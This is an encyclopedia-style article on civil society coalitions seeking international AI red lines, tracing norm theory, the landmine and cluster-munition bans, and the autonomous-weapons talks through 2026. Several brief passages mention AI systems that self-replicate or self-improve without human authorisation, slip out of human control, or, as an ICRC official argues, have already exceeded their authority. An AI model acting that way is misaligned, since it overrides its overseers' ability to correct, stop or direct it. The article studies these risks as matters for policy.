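# Transnational civil society coalitions for international AI red lines

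## What these coalitions are and how campaigns are thought to change state behaviour

Transnational civil society coalitions for international AI red lines are alliances of scientists, Nobel laureates, former officials, non-governmental organisations (NGOs) and AI company staff. They ask governments to agree on AI prohibitions that would apply in every country. They took shape from 2023 onwards, mostly through open letters and short public statements with many signatories. The best known is the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which two NGOs, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched during the United Nations General Assembly in September 2025. Its signatories called on governments to reach an agreement by the end of 2026.

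Campaigns of this kind are much older than AI, and political scientists have argued about them for decades. Price (2003), in *Transnational Civil Society and Advocacy in World Politics*, a review of seven books on the subject, used the term transnational civil society for self-organised advocacy groups that act together across borders for what they take to be the wider public interest. These groups renounce violence and usually have little money or military power, so it is puzzling that governments ever do what they ask. The AI coalitions fit the definition a little awkwardly, because the definition separates civil society from business and OpenAI's chief scientist signed the Global Call.

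### Red lines, and the kinds of agreement that could hold them

An AI red line prohibits an AI use or behaviour that the red line's supporters consider unacceptable in all circumstances. A use red line limits what people may do with AI, for example by banning them from giving an AI system the authority to launch nuclear weapons. A behaviour red line limits what an AI system may be able to do. The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* give the example of systems that can replicate or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation.

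An inspector can catch a breach of a use red line by examining the conduct of an army, a police force or a company, but catching a breach of a behaviour red line requires testing the model itself, because the concern is what it can do, whether or not anyone has yet asked it to. The organisers apply this distinction loosely. They list the uncontrolled release of cyberattack agents under behaviours, though releasing software is something people do.

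Governments and companies can endorse a red line with very different degrees of obligation. In a declaration, states announce a shared principle without accepting a legal duty. All 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of AI in 2021. It opposes social scoring and mass surveillance by AI, but it is not legally binding either. Governments and companies can revise their own voluntary commitments. At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, leading developers pledged to set out thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and each company writes its own thresholds. A treaty creates obligations under international law for the states that join it. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of European states, opened the first treaty on AI for signature on 5 September 2024.

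A legally binding text need not contain any red lines, and a text with no legal force can state a precise prohibition. The Global Call's organisers describe the Council of Europe convention, which is binding, as essentially technology-neutral. It requires its parties to keep AI compatible with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but it does not list banned systems.

Campaigners have long disagreed about whether weak texts are worth having. According to Price, defenders think that a weak text establishes a norm which later campaigns can strengthen, while critics think that it encourages governments not to take international law seriously. Environmental negotiators have often begun with a loose framework treaty and added stricter protocols later. Price concluded that nobody knew how often this approach works in other areas, because researchers had seldom studied weak texts that stayed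 weak.

### The campaigns since 2023

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published its open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* in March 2023. The letter's signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted developers to spend the pause on shared safety protocols, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop voluntarily. Silicon Valley did not heed the request, according to Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025).

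Two months later the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. It made no request of anyone in particular and set no date. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, though none of them had signed the pause letter. The two 2023 texts show a tradeoff that later campaigns have also faced, between making a specific request and getting signatures from the people it would bind.

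In 2024, scientists from China and Western countries named concrete red lines in the Beijing statement of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, including a restriction on systems that replicate or evolve without human oversight. The Global Call followed in September 2025, and by July 2026 more than 300 prominent figures and over 90 organisations had signed it. Its organisers left the choice of specific red lines to later talks between scientists and diplomats. In October 2025, FLI published a petition for a ban on work towards superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Semafor reported that the signatories included Prince Harry, the rapper will.i.am and Donald Trump's former aide Steve Bannon. Early in 2026, more than a thousand staff at Google and OpenAI used an open letter to ask their employers to refuse mass domestic surveillance and fully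 autonomous weapons. A leaders' call followed in September 2026.

### Networks, the boomerang and four tactics

The standard account of how such campaigns operate is *Activists beyond Borders* (1998), by the political scientists Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink. It describes transnational advocacy networks, in which activists, experts, foundations and officials in several countries work together for a shared cause and constantly exchange information.

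Keck and Sikkink called the typical route of influence a boomerang. E-International Relations' *From Transnational to Transcalar* summarises the steps. When a government blocks local activists who are trying to change a policy, the activists turn to international NGOs. The NGOs win over foreign governments or international institutions, which then put pressure on the government that blocked the activists.

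Networks use four tactics. Information politics means quickly supplying credible facts to people who can act on them. Amnesty International, for instance, named "disappearances" and made them a distinct category of human rights abuse. In symbolic politics, campaigners use an event, an image or a person to make a distant problem vivid. A launch at the General Assembly with Nobel laureates among the signatories is an example. Leverage politics means using someone or something stronger to apply pressure. An NGO that gets no hearing in Washington may persuade a G7 government to raise the matter there, or it may threaten a company's sales. Accountability politics means holding the powerful to their promises, which partly explains why campaigners collect non-binding declarations. Amnesty used the Universal Declaration of Human Rights this way for years.

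The AI campaigns use the four tactics but do not quite follow the boomerang pattern, because few of them began with local people whom a government had turned away. *Inverting the Boomerang* (2017) describes a closer fit, in which international NGOs are blocked in international policy, start the campaign themselves, and then look for local partners. This order affects legitimacy, because NGOs in the classic pattern can justify their role by pointing to the local people who asked for their help, while an AI coalition that starts in Paris, Boston or San Francisco needs another justification.

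Keck and Sikkink also argued that campaigns do best when the issue is bodily harm to vulnerable people, with a short chain between the cause and the harm, or legal equality of opportunity. Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, use this idea to explain why campaigns against slavery and for women's suffrage succeeded while a strong temperance campaign, which many of the same people organised, did not. If this is right, a ban on AI-generated child abuse imagery should be an easy case and a ban on self-improving systems a hard one, because the harm from self-improving systems is in the future and the chain leading to it is long and disputed.

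### The life cycle of a norm

Keck and Sikkink describe what campaigners do, while Finnemore and Sikkink examine what happens to the norm that campaigners promote. They define a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity, and divide its development into three stages, each with a different mechanism.

The first stage is emergence, which works through persuasion. Norm entrepreneurs, people with strong views about proper conduct, try to convince an initial group of states. The standard example is Henry Dunant, a Genevan who saw the battle of Solferino in 1859, helped to found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross, and promoted the first Geneva Convention. Dunant and his colleagues had to persuade commanders to stop treating captured medical staff as spoils of war. Entrepreneurs also need a platform. Some build an NGO, and others work from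 a standing body such as the UN or the World Bank, whose structure and staff then shape the norm.

If enough states adopt the norm, a cascade begins, in which other governments adopt it even without pressure at home. Finnemore and Sikkink call the mechanism socialisation, which consists of diplomatic praise and censure, sometimes with material incentives. Governments comply because they want to look legitimate to other states and to their own citizens, because they want to belong, and because their leaders want to think well of themselves. The last stage is internalisation, in which professional training, bureaucratic routine and habit sustain the norm until hardly anyone argues about it, as with women's right to vote today.

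Women's suffrage is their best-documented case. After the Seneca Falls Conference of 1848, it took until 1930 for twenty states to grant women the vote, and none of them did so without strong pressure from suffrage organisations at home. Some forty-eight countries granted women the vote in the following twenty years.

The tipping point lies between a norm's emergence and its cascade. Studies suggest that it rarely comes before about a third of all states have adopted the norm, or 65 of today's 193 UN members. Finnemore and Sikkink present this as a tentative regularity, and acknowledge that scholars had no theory of why norms tip and could not predict when one would.

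Which states adopt a norm matters as well as how many. A critical state is one without which the norm's purpose fails. In the landmine campaign, the critical states were producers and users of mines, such as France and Britain, whose support in 1997 may have helped set off the cascade of adoptions. A state may also be critical because of its moral stature, as South Africa was under Nelson Mandela. Critical states need not be unanimous, since the landmine norm spread even though the United States stayed out.

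Finnemore and Sikkink identify a norm that not everyone obeys yet by looking at how states justify acting against it. American officials explained at length why they needed mines in Korea, which showed that they recognised a norm against mines. Without one, they would have had nothing to explain. The same test works for AI and is more demanding than counting signatures on a declaration.

### Experts and gatekeepers

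Haas (1992) used the term "epistemic communities" for networks of scientists and other experts who share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging evidence, and a policy aim. They have the most influence when governments are uncertain. A minister who does not understand a technical problem also does not know what the national interest in it is, and so turns to specialists, who explain the causes, propose policies and identify where negotiators might agree. On Haas's account, experts therefore help to define a state's interests, which is a deeper influence than lobbying it to change them.

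This kind of influence depends on a reputation for objectivity, and Price warns that experts who lose that reputation often lose their influence. AI researchers are only partly an epistemic community. Those who signed the Global Call share a policy aim and much of a causal picture, but the wider profession disagrees publicly about how likely loss of control is, meaning that people can no longer correct, stop or direct an AI system. A government that dislikes one group's advice can find another group. *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross, 2013) also found that most research on the concept had been limited to groups of scientists and single case studies.

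A cause can have good evidence and committed people behind it and still not get a campaign. Carpenter (2011), in *Vetting the Advocacy Agenda*, observed that since the early 1990s campaigners had secured bans on several weapons but ignored at least as many equivalent ones. She traced much of the selection to the internal decisions of the best-connected organisations in the field. E-International Relations' *Review* of her later book on "lost" causes names the UN, the World Health Organization and Human Rights Watch among these gatekeepers. A small group had been warning about autonomous weapons since 2004, but according to World Politics Review's *The Politics of Advocacy*, the advocacy world virtually ignored the issue until Human Rights Watch took it up in 2012. A coalition launched its campaign in London in April 2013. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2019), in *'Targeting lethal weapons'*, attributes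 the choice of issues to individual professionals, who steer their employers towards those that suit their own expertise and careers.

In July 2026, the Global Call's list of organisations included neither Human Rights Watch nor Amnesty International. Most of those listed were AI safety groups, digital rights groups and research institutes, many of them young. The organisers bypassed the large NGOs that usually act as gatekeepers and relied on the authority of laureates and former heads of government. That may be a good substitute, but Carpenter's work gives some reason for doubt, because a large NGO also brings lawyers, national branches and people who know how a treaty conference runs.

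### What the critics say

Most of these theories grew out of successful campaigns, and Price acknowledged in 2003 that criticism of this had some merit. He wrote that scholars would have to study weak norms that languished or died to show that a weak norm is better than none. They would also have to compare successes with failures systematically to settle whether principle or compromise serves activists better. He did not think this gap discredited the early work, which aimed to refute the view that moral campaigns never matter. A handful of successes is enough for that, but successes alone cannot show how likely a new campaign is to succeed. Finnemore and Sikkink note that many emerging norms never reach a tipping point, but they do not estimate how many.

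Norms can also weaken, although the term "life cycle" suggests that they move in only one direction. Finnemore and Sikkink themselves describe new norms as entering a crowded and contested space. Ryder McKeown argued in 2009 that the American government's defence of harsh interrogation after 2001 showed a norm in regress, with officials working to loosen a prohibition on torture that had seemed beyond debate. Price had already asked whether a run of left-of-centre governments in the West had helped bring about the treaties of the 1990s, and whether a run of hostile ones could undo them. If even the ban on torture can weaken, one should not expect a declaration on AI to hold simply because governments have signed it.

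The most serious objection for AI is that a state that does what campaigners asked may have wanted to do so anyway. Price criticised several of the books he reviewed for never considering this, and he praised the political scientist Matthew Evangelista for doing so. Evangelista argued that contacts between Soviet and Western scientists had changed Soviet policy on nuclear testing and missile defence. He tested whether military demands, American pressure or the economy could explain the changes instead, and he documented occasions when scientists told leaders the opposite of what they wanted to hear and still prevailed. Those occasions are hard to explain without the scientists' influence, unlike cases where an official quotes a campaign's slogan while doing what his ministry had already planned.

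The more a red line rests on shared interests, the more likely states are to accept it, but the harder it is to show that campaigners made a difference. Organisers of campaigns for AI red lines say agreement is feasible because the lines cover only disasters that even rival governments want to avoid. They cite the agreement between the United States and China to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, but both governments had strong reasons to take that position without a campaign.

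### What follows for AI

The United States and China host almost all the developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. This makes them critical states, as Finnemore and Sikkink define the term, for nearly every behaviour red line. If 65 governments banned self-replicating systems but neither of these two joined, the ban would cover hardly any company able to build one. A few other states are arguably critical too, such as the Netherlands and Taiwan, whose firms make the chipmaking machines and chips on which frontier training depends.

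Red lines on how AI is used depend on the conduct of many states, because any government can buy or download a capable model and use it for surveillance. For these red lines, the older pattern, in which a broad coalition forms first and the great powers join later or never, makes more sense. Price asked whether treaties without the great powers were hollow victories, and thought it a question for research. For AI, the answer probably differs from one red line to the next.

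Campaigners should also expect the two critical states, the United States and China, to respond differently. Evangelista found that decentralised states offer many points of entry but have trouble carrying out a new policy, while centralised states are hard to enter but can be greatly influenced by those who do get in. On this pattern, the United States would offer campaigners more points of entry than China, where scientists with Chinese colleagues might matter more than any petition. This extrapolates from the Soviet Union, and Price singled out China as the hard case that the literature had left out.

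Research on human rights finds that campaigns have usually also needed organised allies inside the target country and leaders who care about its reputation. Both can be missing at once. A government that sees AI as a contest with a rival may find restraint more embarrassing than refusing it. Companies could be easier to influence. Keck and Sikkink found that campaigns do better against a firm whose products suffer when the firm's reputation is damaged, and AI developers made written promises at Seoul that campaigners can use for accountability politics.

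Finnemore and Sikkink cite scholars who found that clear, specific norms do better than vague ones, and that new norms do better when campaigners can link them to accepted ones. A ban on AI help with biological weapons could be linked to the Biological Weapons Convention, while a limit on AI self-improvement has no comparable precedent. Yet the statements that attract the most powerful signatories tend to be the least specific, as the CAIS statement was. One possible solution is a division of labour that Price reports from campaigns on nuclear testing, in which radicals raise the pressure and moderates then offer a proposal that looks reasonable. FLI's proposed superintelligence ban and the Global Call could play those roles, whether or not anyone planned it.

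Women's suffrage took more than eighty years to reach its tipping point, while the signatories of the Global Call gave governments about fifteen months. Keck and Sikkink list what networks try to change, starting with the agenda, then governments' language and procedures, and finally policy and conduct. Because the two critical states are uncommitted, the AI campaigns will probably influence the agenda well before they change policy or conduct.

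## From the landmine ban to the campaign against autonomous weapons

Much of what scholars and campaigners believe about treaty campaigns comes from the one against anti-personnel landmines. It set a pattern that diplomats call humanitarian disarmament, in which campaigners judge a weapon by the injuries it causes, regardless of its military role, and a group of willing governments writes a ban without waiting for the states that rely on the weapon. NGOs and governments later repeated the pattern with cluster munitions and nuclear weapons. Since 2013 the Stop Killer Robots campaign has tried to repeat it with autonomous weapons. Its record is the closest thing to a test of AI red lines, because diplomats have spent more than a decade discussing weapons that increasingly depend on AI.

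### The landmine treaty

Six NGOs founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in October 1992, and most of them already worked with mine victims. Handicap International, from France, fitted artificial limbs. The Mines Advisory Group, from Britain, cleared minefields, while medico international, from Germany, and the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation ran rehabilitation projects. Human Rights Watch and Physicians for Human Rights supplied research, and had estimated in a 1991 study of Cambodia that one person in 236 had lost a limb to a mine.

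Defence ministries replied that armies needed landmines. In 1996 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), whose hospitals treated mine wounds, responded with a study by a retired British brigadier, who concluded that mines had usually had little effect on the outcome of wars and that their limited value did not justify the harm to civilians. Commanders from several countries endorsed his conclusions, which made it harder for ministries to dismiss the campaign as naive.

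Governments were then discussing mines under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with protocols on particular weapons. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. In May 1996 they tightened the protocol on mines, for instance by requiring each mine to contain enough metal for detectors to find it, but they did not ban mines.

Canada's government decided to leave that forum. In October 1996 it hosted a conference for about fifty governments that favoured a ban, and on the last day the foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited them to return to Ottawa before the end of 1997 to sign a treaty. He had not consulted most of Canada's allies. Any government could join the talks that followed if it accepted a complete ban as the aim. Austrian diplomats wrote the draft, and at the final conference in Oslo a two-thirds majority could settle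 disputes. The United States asked for an exception for Korea and a long delay before the ban took effect. The other delegations refused, and the United States withdrew. In December 1997, 122 governments signed the treaty, but the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan did not.

Fourteen months passed between Axworthy's invitation and the signing, about as long as the signatories of the Global Call for AI Red Lines gave governments to act. But Axworthy's invitation followed four years of organised campaigning and was addressed to governments that already agreed on what to ban.

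Treaty members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. The campaign's researchers recorded over 9,000 deaths and injuries from mines and other explosive remnants in 1999 and fewer than 4,000 in 2013, though the figure rose again with the wars in Syria, Yemen and Ukraine. Some states that did not join also changed their conduct. The United States stopped making anti-personnel mines, and researchers know of only one time its forces used them in Afghanistan or Iraq. The treaty was not the only reason, since Congress had already stopped exports in 1992.

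The restraint has also proved reversible. The stigma against anti-personnel mines was strongest when few governments thought they needed them. Russian forces have mined large parts of Ukraine, and in 2024 the American government agreed to supply Ukraine with the mines. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, gave notice that they would leave the treaty.

### Cluster munitions and nuclear weapons

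A cluster munition scatters many small bomblets, some of which fail to explode and then act like mines. Israel fired large numbers of them into southern Lebanon in 2006. That November the CCW's members again failed to agree on negotiations, so Norway followed Canada's example and invited willing governments to Oslo. In May 2008, 107 governments adopted a ban in Dublin, and 94 signed it that December. The treaty also made stigmatizing the weapon a diplomatic duty by requiring members to discourage other countries from using it.

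The United States did not join the treaty, but in 2008 the Pentagon promised to give up its less reliable cluster munitions within ten years. The last American manufacturer stopped making them in 2016. The Pentagon dropped its promise in 2017, and from 2023 the United States sent cluster munitions to Ukraine. The treaty had a clearer effect inside the CCW. When the United States and other outsiders sought a weaker protocol there in 2011, about fifty states refused, partly because they feared that such a protocol would make the weapon respectable again. They could block it because of the consensus rule that had frustrated the campaigners in 2006.

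The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), which began in 2007, copied the landmine campaign's emphasis on victims. Norway, Mexico and Austria hosted conferences on what a nuclear explosion does to people. Governments that supported the campaign then used the UN General Assembly, where a majority can open negotiations. In July 2017, 122 states voted for the ban treaty, but no nuclear-armed state took part.

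None of the nine nuclear-armed states has given up a weapon because of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. A few investors responded to it, including the Dutch civil servants' pension fund, which announced in 2018 that it would sell its holdings in nuclear weapons producers. In 2020 the Associated Press reported that American officials had urged governments that had ratified the treaty to withdraw. The United States evidently thought the treaty could do it some harm, but its opposition doesn't show that the treaty changed its conduct.

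### The campaign against autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without anyone approving the strike. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) defines these weapons by what they do, whatever they look like. Many military drones don't qualify because a remote operator chooses the target, and some autonomous weapons use no AI. ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) objects that users will probably not know who or what the weapon will strike, or when and where.

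People from the landmine campaign helped start Stop Killer Robots, including Jody Williams, who had shared the Nobel Peace Prize with that campaign. Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch, who had also worked on landmines, coordinated the coalition in its early years. It now has more than 300 member organisations, according to Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*.

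The campaigners at first demanded a pre-emptive ban on all fully autonomous weapons. They now ask for a ban on those that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, with restrictions on the rest. The ICRC takes a similar position. The narrower demand would let governments keep some autonomous systems, such as those that shoot down incoming missiles, and it has attracted a few governments that want to do so. Stop Killer Robots reported that the supporters of a Brazilian paper in favour of negotiations included states with a declared military interest in autonomous weapons.

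CCW members began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014 and later set up a group of governmental experts. By 2021 its Belgian chair had drafted a report that would have banned some systems, regulated others and instructed the group to "negotiate an instrument". A small group of states, including the United States, Britain, India and Russia, blocked that text on the last day of the meeting, according to Stop Killer Robots' *GGE pushes decisions to critical Review Conference* (2021). In December 2021 the CCW's Sixth Review Conference told the experts to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". Stop Killer Robots complained that they were given only ten days in 2022 to do so.

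The campaigners thought this failure would lead to another treaty process like Ottawa's. In a press release published by UNA-UK, a British member of the coalition, they accused a minority of states, including the United States and Russia, of using the consensus rule to hold the majority hostage. They compared the moment to the conditions that had led to earlier treaties outside the convention. But no government set a date and place for signing a treaty on autonomous weapons, and the talks continued in Geneva. After the 2022 meetings, Stop Killer Robots told delegates that the convention was deadlocked.

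In October 2023 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, jointly called for a treaty by 2026. A month later Russia objected to observers attending the CCW's annual meeting, and members had to hold the whole session informally, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW meeting of high contracting parties concludes with lowest common denominator outcomes*. They agreed that the experts would meet for ten days a year to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", again by consensus, and report to the next Review Conference, in 2026. Procedural fights over the convention had by then made delegations reluctant to lead its work, and Reaching Critical Will (2025) noted the difficulty of finding one willing to chair that conference.

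The experts adopted their final report in September 2026. They had agreed on a description of autonomous weapons, the need for human control and judgment, and restrictions for systems that cannot comply with the laws of war. Human Rights Watch (2026) counted 76 states that favoured moving to negotiations, 70 of them members of the CCW. But it also reported that Russia, the United States and others had insisted on removing, among other things, references to ethics, to the design and development of the weapons, and to their predictability and reliability.

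### Four years of votes in the General Assembly

The UN General Assembly gave campaigners a second forum, where no state has a veto. Every autumn since 2023, governments have voted on a non-binding resolution about autonomous weapons in the First Committee, where all members discuss disarmament, and then in the full Assembly.

Their demands have grown with each round. CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons* records that in 2023 the sponsors asked the secretary-general to collect views from states, civil society, scientists and industry for a report. Common Dreams notes that the United States voted for that resolution in the full Assembly. Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) reports that the 2024 text mandated talks in New York that would include all states for the first time. Human Rights Watch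 (2024) called the final vote on it a record. Ninety-six states attended the talks in May 2025.

That autumn Austria and 30 co-sponsors asked the CCW's members to finish the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiation". Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) criticised the wording as too modest. The full General Assembly adopted the text in December as *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). In October 2026 the sponsors called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument", the wording campaigners had wanted, according to Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026). Magnus Løvold writes for the newsletter of Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty.

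| Year | First Committee (for, against, abstaining) | Full Assembly (for, against, abstaining) | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164, 5, 8 | 152, 4, 11 | CADE; Common Dreams |
| 2024 | 161, 3, 13 | 166, 3, 15 | Stop Killer Robots; Human Rights Watch |
| 2025 | 156, 5, 8 | 164, 6, 7 | Stop Killer Robots; UN General Assembly |
| 2026 | 163, 5, 9 | usually votes in December | Løvold |

The resolutions kept their majority, and support stayed roughly level while the request became more demanding, which is a gain for the campaign. Five states voted against in committee in both 2023 and 2026, but only Russia and Belarus did so both times. The other opponents of the first resolution, in 2023, were India, Mali and Niger. In 2026 they were Israel and North Korea, which had abstained in 2023, and the United States, which has the largest military budget and had voted in favour.

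China abstained in committee in 2023 and 2026. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, of the French Institute of International Relations, told Excélsior that China's ambiguous position is deliberate, since Beijing says it favours a binding instrument once conditions are ripe.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 and had several proposals to consider. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol at the end. The ICRC and the NGOs wanted binding rules within a year. The United States proposed five years of discussion about voluntary guidelines.

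On the first day, Russia held up the meeting by objecting to the agenda. Excélsior had reported that Russia was fighting over procedure to stop the European Union from denouncing the war in Ukraine at the conference. In a video message that day, Guterres asked delegates to start work on a binding instrument with clear prohibitions. Diplomats negotiated until 4.30 on Saturday morning, according to KPBS's *Killer robots* (2026).

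The members agreed to two more years of work. Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", so they decided instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" (Løvold, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, 2026). The president of the conference, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, confirmed that some delegations had objected to the word (Yeni Şafak, *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*). The expert group will also recommend whether the instrument should be a binding protocol (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026), so the rules that emerge in 2028 may be voluntary.

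Estimates of how many governments wanted more than this depend on the question asked. Mother Jones (2026) wrote that nearly 100 countries had pushed for the quick adoption of binding rules, over the opposition of arms producers including the United States, Israel and Russia. In August, Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) had counted 130 countries that supported a binding instrument in principle. The 163 votes in the First Committee are weaker evidence of support for binding rules, because the resolution did not specify that the instrument should be binding. The best measure of support for a treaty conference is probably the 76 governments that had said they were ready to negotiate. They make up more than a third of UN members, the share at which Finnemore and Sikkink expect norms to reach a tipping point, but they have endorsed only a negotiation and have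 not yet accepted a rule.

The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" and insisted that a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Max Tegmark, the founder of the Future of Life Institute, complained that states had agreed only to keep talking, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

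Both readings have some merit. The experts' instructions have moved from "possible measures" in 2021 to "a set of elements" in 2023 and "an instrument" in 2026. The Americans did not get their five years or a guarantee that the rules would be voluntary. But the chair's 2021 draft already included the word "negotiate", and five years later a handful of governments could still strike it out. The same governments will be able to veto the text and its legal status in 2028.

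The treaty's supporters may also have had a way around the veto. Stop Killer Robots notes that under Article 8 of the convention, a state can propose a protocol in writing, and the secretary-general must convene a negotiating conference open to all states if a majority of members, 65 of 128, agree. Seventy had already declared support for negotiations. Some of them might still be unwilling to call a conference against the wishes of Washington and Moscow, so the campaign's count could overstate support for one. NGOs have also suggested moving the matter to the General Assembly, as supporters of the nuclear ban did.

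### The conditions that frontier AI would have to meet

The negotiators in Oslo could define an anti-personnel mine in one sentence, as a mine set off by a person's presence, proximity or contact. Inspectors can count mines and watch engineers blow them up. Experts in Geneva took more than a decade to describe autonomous weapons, and a frontier AI model is even harder to define, because the same model can write school essays and look for security holes in a power grid. Regulators can use the computing power used in training as a proxy, as the European Union does in its AI Act, but more efficient training methods make any threshold based on it obsolete. Red lines on how people use AI are much easier to write down than red lines on how AI systems behave.

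Victims were the landmine campaign's best advocates. Fewer people can say for certain that an autonomous weapon injured them. In Sudan, drone strikes caused more than 80 per cent of the 1,390 civilian casualties in the first half of 2026, according to a UN report cited by Mother Jones, but those strikes were not all autonomous. A News notes that public information does not always show how much humans were involved in an attack.

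Among AI harms, sexual imagery most resembles landmines because it already has victims who can speak about it. *From AI to 'killer robots'* (Global Issues, 2026) reports that Annalena Baerbock, president of the General Assembly, has cited figures that 99 per cent of deepfakes are sexual and 96 per cent target women and girls. Campaigners concerned about loss of control have no victims to bring to a conference, so they rely on scientists' forecasts and, increasingly, on incidents. Nuclear campaigners also warned of a future catastrophe, but they could invite survivors from Hiroshima. Laurent Gisel, head of the ICRC's weapons unit, argued before the Geneva meeting that AI agents had already shown that they can exceed their authority.

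Frontier AI looks least like a landmine in its military value. Many drones in Ukraine use AI to steer themselves over the last 500 metres to the target, and the Pentagon has used AI tools, including Anthropic's Claude, in its war against Iran, according to Mother Jones. AI also has enormous commercial value, which landmines never had. Campaigners can reply that they want to ban only a few kinds of system and that no general wants a weapon that ignores orders. This ought to be their best argument, and the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons tested it. The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot predict, which are of doubtful value to any army. Yet Russia and the United States had references to predictability and reliability removed from the experts' report. Governments may accept that a kind of system is dangerous and still refuse to let others judge whether their own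 systems are of that kind.

Some armies that need the technology do support rules. Ukraine, whose forces depend heavily on drones, was among the countries that backed or would have accepted a protocol, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026).

A champion state has to pay for conferences, supply a draft and set a date that embarrasses hesitant governments. Autonomous weapons have had several sponsors, but none has played the role Canada played in the landmine ban. In principle a middle power could take that role for AI, though its diplomats would depend on companies in other countries for access to the models they wanted to regulate. A stake in the industry can also make a government cautious. Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, declined before the Geneva conference to back a binding treaty on autonomous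 weapons, according to a report in The National that Common Dreams reproduced.

Bypassing a consensus forum would be simple for frontier AI, because no existing treaty body is responsible for it and any group of governments can start negotiations. But the landmine campaigners benefited from failing at the CCW first. After the 1996 protocol, Axworthy could argue that a separate treaty was the only way to get a ban. AI campaigners who began with a treaty among willing states would have to explain why they had not first tried to include everyone, but an attempt that fails can take as long as the talks on autonomous weapons have.

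AI products that hundreds of millions of people use every day are harder to stigmatize than landmines, which maim farmers. Campaigners could still stigmatize particular conduct, such as releasing a model that helps people build a biological weapon. AI developers also have more to lose from a bad reputation than mine manufacturers did.

### Whether a treaty works without the great powers

Stop Killer Robots argues that if some states do not want new rules, those that still value international law should write them anyway. The case for this rests partly on the earlier bans. States that stayed outside the landmine and cluster munitions treaties still changed some of their behaviour, and when they reversed those changes, campaigners could criticise them using a written standard. Weapons also spread while other states wait for the United States and Russia. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute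 told KPBS that autonomous weapons, unlike nuclear ones, are easy for individuals, armed groups and criminals to buy or build. If that is right, most of the states whose participation matters are not great powers, and a treaty among a hundred of them could close factories, export routes and markets.

Sceptics can accept all of this for weapons and still doubt that it applies to frontier AI, because much of the landmine treaty's benefit came within its members' own territory. Cambodia, Angola and Mozambique all joined, and they benefited from mine clearance at home whether or not the United States signed. A system that escaped human control would endanger people outside the country that trained it. A government without a frontier developer gives up nothing by signing a ban on such systems, and signing does not make its own citizens safer. The nuclear ban is the closer comparison, because the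 states with nuclear weapons have them on their own territory and have not joined.

Campaigners have one source of leverage that the nuclear ban lacked. States that ban an AI system could refuse to let companies sell it in their markets, run it in their data centres or supply it to their governments, and a company that earns much of its revenue abroad would lose sales. That could work for a product such as a surveillance tool or an image generator, but it would do much less about a model that a company uses internally to design its successor, because the company can do that without selling anything abroad.

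## Joint statements by scientists from rival countries

Any rule for models that companies use only internally would need the consent of the United States and China, where most of those companies are based. Since 2023, senior scientists from both countries have written joint proposals for such rules, mostly at meetings called the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Diplomats call such talks Track 2, as opposed to official Track 1 negotiations, because the participants do not negotiate for their governments. The best-known result is a list of five red lines from a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, which the organisers of the Global Call later cited as a sign of growing consensus.

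### Who convenes the dialogues and how they agree on a text

Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang convened the first meeting at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, in October 2023, shortly before the British government's AI Safety Summit. Bengio, of the Université de Montréal, and Yao, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, had both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Russell teaches at the University of California, Berkeley. Zhang, a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu, founded Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research.

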